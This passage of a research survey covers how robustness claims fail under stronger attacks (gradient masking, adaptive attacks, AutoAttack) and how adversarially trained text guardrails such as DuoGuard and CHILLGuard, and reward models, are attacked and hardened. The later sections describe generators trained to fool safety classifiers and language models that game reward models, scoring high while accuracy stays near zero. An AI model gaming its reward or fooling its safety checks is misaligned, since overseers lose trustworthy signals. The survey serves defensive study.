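Suppose someone defends the four-input classifier from earlier by rounding every input to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before classifying it. Rounding makes the score a step function of the input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. The attack therefore leaves $(0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7)$ unchanged, the score stays at 0.9, and the classifier appears robust. But the adversarial example for the undefended classifier, $(0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.85)$, already consists of multiples of 0.05, so rounding doesn't change it and its score is still $-0.3$.

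In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. The gradient may be missing or wrong, as with rounding. It may be random, because the defence makes random choices at test time, or it may vanish or explode, because the defence runs a long computation before classifying. They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part.

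An attacker can get around these problems by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there, averaging it over many random draws, or searching over other variables whose gradients are usable.

Stopping an attack too early, like masking, makes a classifier look more robust than it is, as longer attacks on Baytaş and Deb's classifier showed. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps. They argue against limiting the attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, because a defence that only slows an attack down does not make the classifier more robust.

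An attack can also optimise the wrong objective. Many defences add a filter or a detector to the classifier, and a standard attack may not take it into account. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with adaptive attacks. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used only well-known tools to weaken all thirteen defences they selected from recent conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The original tests had often reused an attack built for an older defence, or maximised a quantity that could rise without causing the classifier to make an error.

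Training against a weak attack also leaves a classifier vulnerable to stronger ones. Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, reached 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its inventors combined it with adversarial training against their own attack. The classifier had learned to resist only that attack, and a stronger one from Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% they measured for adversarial training alone.

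### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest masking.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than iterated ones | The iterated attack has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones | A white-box attacker could use the same images |
| Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail | Without a limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture |
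| Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | Gradients should be a better guide than chance |
| A much larger budget causes no more errors | The attacker gains options and loses none |

The rounding example shows the second sign, and so do Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifiers, because old adversarial examples fooled them more often than new ones did. Jiang and colleagues found none of these signs in their classifiers.

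Finding none of these signs is reassuring but not conclusive, since Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that later researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They focus on defences that inject random noise into the network, because the apparent robustness of these defences can come mostly from obfuscated gradients.

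### AutoAttack and its blind spots

Testing a classifier against several attacks together gives a lower and more accurate estimate of its robust accuracy than testing it against any one of them. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 30 of 100 images, and 10 of those images are the same. Robust accuracy is 70% against each attack alone, but 50% against an attacker who can try both. Most of the papers described here report a separate accuracy for each attack and leave out this combined figure.

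AutoAttack (2020) combines four attacks. Two are versions of APGD. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses only the classifier's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. The user has no settings to tune, so a defence's inventors can't weaken the test by accident, and results from different papers are comparable.

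The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its maintainers accept that adaptive attacks are valuable, but consider them too slow and too specific to each defence to standardise. They argue that AutoAttack is accurate enough in most cases if the benchmark limits which models are eligible. For example, it excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop for every prediction, such as Defense-GAN. Tramèr and colleagues are more sceptical of automation and insist that every defence needs an attack tuned to it.

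The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. The difference matters most for models that add a component to an existing robust network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent at a budget of 8/255.

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
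| The same network with MeanSparse | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58 | 66.56 |
| The same network with a neural ODE block | 71.28 | 64.20 |

MeanSparse removes small variations around the average of a network's internal features. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. In all three pairs, the extra component raised accuracy under AutoAttack but made the model less robust than the original network under more careful attacks. *VanillaBench* still lists the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10 because it uses the AutoAttack column, while RobustBench ranks the model second.

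### Defense-GAN: from 96% to 3%

Defense-GAN assumes that a generator trained on natural images can't reproduce an adversarial perturbation. For each input $x$, it searches for the generator input $z$ that minimises $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$ and classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. Samangouei and colleagues used 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. The generator never trains against the classifier, so Defense-GAN is not a game between attacker and classifier.

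The tests of the defence used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In white-box attacks on four defended MNIST classifiers, accuracy was between 95.6% and 98.9% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and between 91.6% and 98.9% under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack. Without the defence, accuracy under Carlini–Wagner was at most 14.1%. The adversarial training baseline also did poorly under Carlini–Wagner, but it had trained only on FGSM examples.

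Samangouei and colleagues consider it an advantage that gradient attacks on Defense-GAN are hard to carry out, since the attacker must pass the gradient back through every step of the search. For one classifier, accuracy under FGSM rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. They took this as greater robustness, but Athalye and colleagues suspected that the longer search made the gradient less useful to the attacker. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should always succeed, yet it had fooled even the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.

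They first tested the defence as if its search worked perfectly, by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would return unchanged. They found one for every digit, at an average $\ell_2$ distance of about 2.1 from the original, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. So the principle behind the defence adds little protection.

But the real search is imperfect and moved these images far enough for the classifier to label them correctly again. A second attack, which used an approximate gradient for the search, reduced accuracy to 55%. The largest successful perturbations had an $\ell_2$ size of about 4, equivalent to turning 16 black pixels white. That is large for MNIST, but Defense-GAN's original Carlini–Wagner test did not limit perturbation size.

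Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, broke the defence almost completely. Their attack also searches among the generator's outputs, but it looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong on average after small random shifts, because such an image is more likely to remain adversarial when the defence's search moves it slightly. The attack reduced accuracy to 3% with the same budget and settings as Athalye and colleagues used, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

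Jalal and colleagues then trained a classifier against a related attack. The attack searches for two generator inputs whose images are similar but receive very different predictions, and the classifier learns to give both images similar predictions. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, this gave 96.26% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for TRADES. The generator's weights stay fixed, and using it narrows the search to images that look like digits. The benefit depends on how well the generator covers the real data, and good coverage is easier to achieve for digits than for photographs.

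### Detectors that resemble a critic

Two methods in this field are abbreviated GAT. Lee and colleagues' Generative Adversarial Trainer trains a network to produce perturbations. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019), also known as "GAT: Generative Adversarial Training", has no generator network and uses PGD for its attacks. In its name, "generative" refers to what the trained networks learn about the images in each class.

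Yin and colleagues train one detector $h_k$ for each class $k$:

$$\min_{h_k}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\neq k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{y=k}\big[L(h_k(x),1)\big]$$

Each detector learns to accept natural images of its own class and reject images of other classes, even after PGD has altered those other images to raise the detector's score. The detectors resemble the outputs of Matyasko and Chau's critic. However, Yin and colleagues attack the detectors themselves instead of a classifier, keep the perturbations within a budget, and still use the detectors after training.

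The detectors are used in two classifiers. In the integrated classifier, an ordinary network predicts a class and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The generative classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. A rejected adversarial example counts as a success for the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to hold because its design was simple, its inventors had written an adaptive attack, and images attacked towards a class took on visible features of that class. But that attack's loss was flawed. Against the generative classifier, it raised the highest score among the wrong classes and ignored the score of the right one. Suppose a picture of a dog scores 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". An attack that raises both scores by 3 increases its objective from 2 to 5, but the answer is still "dog".

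The loss for the integrated classifier had a similar fault. For example, once the ordinary network had changed its answer to "cat", the attack might target the "horse" detector, even though only the "cat" detector could accept the image.

Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the most successful attack. They set the rejection threshold so that the system rejected 5% of unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the integrated classifier and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. Plain PGD training achieves more than 37%. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and restarting the attack ten times lowered robust accuracy by only one more point, so 37% is probably close to the generative classifier's true robust accuracy.

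These results don't carry over directly to Matyasko and Chau's classifier, which works without its critic at test time. But they weaken the evidence from its natural-looking adversarial examples. Yin and colleagues' attacked images also looked meaningful, and the originally reported robust accuracy was still 18 points too high. Such images suggest that a classifier has some robustness, but they don't show how much.

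### What the original papers tested

The table lists the tests used to evaluate the main methods described so far. Budgets are $\ell_\infty$ limits for pixel values from 0 to 1 unless otherwise noted. "Transferred" means the attacker computed the adversarial examples on a different network.

| Method | Data | Budget | Attacks | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | None fixed in training | One-step gradient | Full; transferred |
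| Hamm and Mehra | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 to 0.2 on MNIST | FGSM, trained attack network | Full; stored examples |
| Samangouei and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3; none for Carlini–Wagner | FGSM with and without a random start, Carlini–Wagner | Full; FGSM also transferred |
| Matyasko and Chau | MNIST | None; smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation | DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, their own | Full |
| Liu and Hsieh | CIFAR-10, 143 ImageNet classes | 0.02 on CIFAR-10, among others; up to 0.015 on ImageNet | PGD | Full |
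| Wang and Yu | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.3; 0.05; 8/256 | FGSM, 10-step PGD, new generator | Full; transferred |
| GanDef | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD up to 20 steps | Full |
| Yin and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 and 0.4; 8/255 and 12/255 | PGD on classifier and detectors | Full |
| Jalal and colleagues | MNIST | $\ell_2$ of 1.5 | PGD | Full |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.031 on CIFAR-10 | PGD up to 100 steps, Carlini–Wagner, random search | Full; transferred |
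| Baytaş and Deb | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner up to 100 steps | Full |

Li and colleagues (Triple-GAN) and Vandenhende and colleagues ran no attacks on their classifiers. Only Jiang and colleagues, and Baytaş and Deb, combined a budget close to today's standard with long attacks of more than one kind. Most of the other papers predate AutoAttack.

The re-evaluations by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues cover only two of the methods in the table, Defense-GAN and Yin and colleagues' detectors. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes none of the table's methods. The figures from Lee and colleagues, Wang and Yu, Jiang and colleagues, and Matyasko and Chau therefore remain upper limits, and it is unclear how far a stronger attack would lower them.

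Among related methods, Jang and colleagues' generator, mixtures of classifiers and Grathwohl and colleagues' energy-based model all did poorly in the tests by other researchers described earlier. RobustBench lists Jang and colleagues' method at 34.95% robust accuracy on a small network.

A newer learned attacker has done better. LAS-AT, a form of adversarial training with a learnable attack strategy, scores 57.61% on the leaderboard, which is good for a model trained without extra or synthetic images. But a network of the same type, also trained without extra images, reached 57.14% with a fixed attack. On a smaller network, LAS-AT leads another fixed-attack method by 56.26% to 56.17%. So a defence trained with a learned attack can survive AutoAttack, but in these comparisons learning the attack adds half a point at most.

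### The standard in 2026

Plain PGD training has held up much better against stronger attacks than Defense-GAN. RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' method at 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, less than two points below the figure they reported under PGD. The best method on the leaderboard is now nearly 30 points higher.

The best CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, has 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. The model was trained on 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, found no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024, and the best 2026 result described earlier, from Huang, Chen and Lin, is lower at 72.03%. Robustness also still lowers clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on clean images, almost six points below the best ordinary classifier.

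In the top ten entries, generators supply training data and do not attack the classifier. All ten models depend on synthetic images, either in their own training or through a network they build on, and none of the notes on them mentions a trained generator or critic as an opponent.

On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four networks chosen for their high robustness, all trained against three-step PGD. The best, a Swin-L transformer, scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack. A ConvNeXt-L came second, with 60.1% under AutoAttack. These figures come from 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Other published models may score higher.

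Reznik and colleagues also tested these networks with an attack that no perturbation budget covers. They searched the inputs of a pretrained GAN for images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it. The networks agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks gave different answers and exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The narrow range does show that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others.

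A more informative test used 17 robust models that had played no part in making the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap doesn't contradict the networks' AutoAttack scores, which cover only changes of up to 4/255 to existing photographs.

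## Does the same game work for text classifiers?

Chatbots often have a guardrail, a text classifier that flags harmful inputs and outputs. Another kind of classifier, a reward model, scores a chatbot's answers during training. Since 2025, several groups have trained both kinds against a generator that learns to find their errors. The game has the same structure as with images, but attacks on text lack the gradients and the perturbation budget that image attacks rely on.

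### Words instead of pixels

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can't move one token a small distance towards another. A classifier converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which an attacker can perturb by following gradients. But *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) points out that a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any feasible text. Its method still trains on such embeddings as a rough stand-in for real attacks, and also uses a language model to paraphrase malicious texts.

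A trained generator meets the same obstacle. It draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and no gradient passes through the draw. Reinforcement learning gets around this by using the classifier's error as a reward $r$:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[r(\tilde x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(\tilde x)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tilde x)\big]$$

Here $p_\phi(\tilde x)$ is the probability that a generator with weights $\phi$ writes the text $\tilde x$. The generator writes a batch of texts, and the update makes the high-reward ones more likely. The update needs no gradient from the classifier, but each text provides only one number, its reward, whereas the gradient in an image attack shows which way to change every pixel.

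The budget has no good equivalent for text either. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with a one-word change, and translating the sentence keeps its meaning even though every word changes. The game therefore needs some way other than distance to check whether a generated text's label is still correct.

### DuoGuard's game

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built DuoGuard, a guardrail for English, French, German and Spanish. They started from about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. The generator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, takes a seed text with label $y$ (safe or unsafe) and writes a new text that should have the same label. The game is

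$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y|\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training. The KL term takes the place of the budget, but it limits how far the generator drifts from its original habits, not how far a text moves from its seed.

The best generator against a fixed classifier writes each text with probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde x)\,p_\theta(y|\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$. Suppose it can write only two texts, equally likely under $p_{\text{ref}}$, and the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other. The generator then writes the harder text 75% of the time with $\beta=1$, 50.3% of the time with $\beta=100$, and practically always with $\beta=0.01$.

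In each round, the generator writes eight new texts per seed. The untrained copy of the generator then rates each text for harm from 1 to 5. Deng and colleagues keep a text from a safe seed only if it scores 2 or less, and one from an unsafe seed only if it scores 3 or more. They also discard refusals and texts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters. They add the remaining texts that the classifier gets wrong to the training set, then retrain the classifier from scratch on the whole set. Keeping the texts from earlier rounds should help prevent the forgetting that Hamm and Mehra saw on MNIST.

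The generator learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. The preferred text passes the harm rating and fools the classifier. The other text normally passes the rating but doesn't fool the classifier. If a seed has no such text, one that fools the classifier but fails the rating can be used instead, which discourages the generator from fooling the classifier by changing the true label. The objective gives more reward for worse errors, but these pairs record only whether the classifier was right or wrong.

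The method depends heavily on the harm rating. Because only misclassified texts enter the training set, wrong labels pile up there, as they do with images generated from scratch. The judge and the generator also start as the same model, so they may make mistakes on the same texts. Deng and colleagues don't report how often people agree with the ratings.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Deng and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium and that the two players converge to it at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The proof assumes a finite set of possible texts and lets each player jump straight to its best reply among all probability distributions. The classifier must give every label a probability of at least $\gamma$, and the generator, averaged over seeds, must write every text with a probability of at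 least $\alpha$. Convergence then follows if $\beta$ is large enough to satisfy

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta}\,\gamma^{-1-1/\beta} < 1$$

where $\delta$ is a lower bound on the constant that makes the generator's probabilities add up to one.

This condition is hard to satisfy. With two labels, $\gamma$ can't exceed ½, and with $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ can't exceed $1/N$, so $\beta$ must be greater than $8N$. Even for a language with only 1,000 possible texts, $\beta$ must exceed 8,000. At that value, a text whose right label gets a probability of 1% becomes only about 0.06% more likely relative to one whose right label gets 100%. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only when the generator hardly learns anything. The experiments used $\beta=0.01$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the game may still converge at that value, but the proof gives no reason to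 expect it.

### DuoGuard against larger guardrails

The table gives F1 scores on English texts. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 100. LlamaGuard3 is a guardrail from Meta. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Benchmark | LlamaGuard3, 1B | LlamaGuard3, 8B | DuoGuard, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
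| XSTest | 43.4 | 88.4 | 82.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.8 | 79.0 | 70.8 |
| ToxicChat | 22.3 | 54.0 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | 51.6 | 70.1 | 86.1 |
| RTP-LX | 54.6 | 48.5 | 91.7 |
| XSafety | 62.3 | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| Average | 45.2 | 63.4 | 74.9 |

On English benchmarks, DuoGuard scores 11.5 points higher on average than the larger LlamaGuard3 model, which is sixteen times its size, and takes 16 milliseconds per text instead of 59. In German, DuoGuard averages 71.9 and LlamaGuard3 61.3. But much of the English lead comes from one benchmark, RTP-LX, and DuoGuard's seed data include the training sets of two others, ToxicChat and BeaverTails. On the remaining three English benchmarks, LlamaGuard3 averages 69.3 and DuoGuard 67.2.

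It is also unclear how much the game contributed. Deng and colleagues report results for two rounds, and the first round's texts come from the untrained generator, so the final classifier has trained against a generator that had been trained only once. The image games update both players thousands of times. Results in French, German and Spanish improved substantially after the first round, when only 13% of the new texts were in English. That gain shows the value of more data in those languages, which an ordinary language model could have supplied.

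### What does training the generator add?

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, adapted DuoGuard's loop to Chinese and tested this directly. They compared classifiers trained on a seed set of 405,007 texts alone, on the seed set plus rewrites from an untrained generator, and on the seed set plus rewrites from a generator trained once against the classifier. The F1 scores are from their own test set. The modified DPO varies $\beta$ during training based on how well the generator already separates the preferred texts from the others.

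| Classifier size | Seed set only | Untrained generator | Trained with DPO | Trained with modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.80 | 77.43 | 72.57 | 82.72 |
| 4B | 79.89 | 85.46 | 88.45 | 89.43 |
| 8B | 78.87 | 84.42 | 88.85 | 89.77 |

For the largest classifier, the untrained generator adds 5.6 points and training the generator adds another 5.4. Training it to seek out the classifier's errors therefore helps about as much as having the extra texts. With the smallest classifier, a generator trained by plain DPO did almost five points worse than the untrained one. The classifier's size can't be the whole explanation, since the modified DPO worked well at the same size.

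One of the rules for choosing pairs may let label errors through. It ranks a badly rated text that fools the classifier above a well-rated one that doesn't, so it could reward the kind of text that DuoGuard's rules penalise.

Yu and colleagues built their test set with the same pipeline as their training data. On five collections of prompts from other groups, their 8B classifier still averages 74.5, compared with 59.8 for Qwen3Guard-8B-Strict, the strongest rival on their own test set. They compared generators only on their own test set, so it is unknown how much the trained generator contributes to the lead on the other five collections.

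### Reward models

A reward model faces an attacker even when nobody builds one, because the language model trained against it learns to produce whatever scores well. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), language models trained against process reward models, which score each step of a solution, reached rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while their accuracy stayed near zero.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write answers that attack a target reward model. The attacker's reward is $R_1-\lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is a second reward model's score and $\lambda$ is about 10. An answer must also score above the usual level on the target. With $\lambda=10$, an answer with $R_1=1.5$ and $R_2=-2$ gives a reward of 21.5, while one with $R_1=3$ and $R_2=1$ gives $-7$, so the attacker is trained to find answers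 that only the target scores highly. The second model's score is used to tell whether an answer is really bad, so the attack will miss a bad answer that both models overrate.

Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models. Bukharin and colleagues then applied the method to their own smaller reward model. They added about 1,000 training pairs that rank an ordinary answer above an adversarial one, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack stopped working. When they used the resulting reward model to train a language model, its answers kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The procedure took three times as much computation. The score on RewardBench, a standard test, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a fixed benchmark would not have shown most of the benefit.

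*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) stays closer to the image games and alternates between training the generator and the reward model every five gradient steps. The generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution. It earns $+1$ for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the reward model rejects and $-1$ for a step that is still correct. Fixed rules check whether the step is correct by comparing it, including its numbers and the order of its operations, with a reference solution. The method therefore needs no second model as judge, but it works only where a reference solution exists.

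They also offer a convergence theorem, but say they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice. The argument assumes that penalising each player separately is enough to stabilise the game, which isn't true in general. Suppose one player controls $x$ and gains $-x^2/2+2xy$, and the other controls $y$ and gains $-y^2/2+2xy$. Each has a single best reply to the other, but starting from $x=y=1$, both gradients are positive and $x$ and $y$ grow without bound. As with DuoGuard, the penalty has to be strong relative to the players' influence on each other.

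Their main test uses the reward model to guide four language models through mathematics problems. Accuracy is on average 2.3 points higher than with ReST-MCTS, a reward model trained without an adversary, according to the paper's table, although its text gives 3.4. Accuracy does not improve on MATH500, which resembles the training data, but rises by 5.2 points on the harder OlympiadBench. Juneja and colleagues also used the reward model to train a language model, which reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% for training with ReST-MCTS, so in that run, at least, training for a high reward did not reduce accuracy.

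### Variety, and attacks from outside the game

The evidence that a generator loses variety is more direct for text than for images. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the final language model worse, and they attributed this to the answers' lack of variety. Their attacker exposed a different flaw in each of the three leading reward models. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, and another to answers without punctuation.

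Juneja and colleagues reward both players for keeping their outputs varied, and accuracy fell by about four points without this bonus. Their reward model still accepts solutions that apply a theorem where its conditions don't hold. They suspect the generator has trouble producing such errors, which would have given the reward model little chance to learn to recognize them.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) states that adversarial training makes text classifiers robust mostly to the attacks they trained on. Neither DuoGuard nor CHILLGuard has been tested against a new generator trained against the finished classifier, the test that revealed the weakness of Wang and Yu's image classifier. Good benchmark scores are a poor substitute for that test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B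 classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly but only 33.8% of the prompts that didn't come from public datasets.

Reward models have had a tougher test, because training a language model on their scores is itself a new attack. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a detector against a language model that learns to exploit a frozen reward model. A detector trained on one kind of task also helped to suppress exploits on others.

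*FORK* (2026) tests every version of an attacker against every version of a guardrail, over four updates of each. The guardrail improved mainly in the early rounds, after which attacks still succeeded 33% to 38% of the time on average. Each new attacker still beat the current guardrail more often than the previous attacker did, by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The test reused the 65 pairs from training, so the smallest gain amounts to about one pair.
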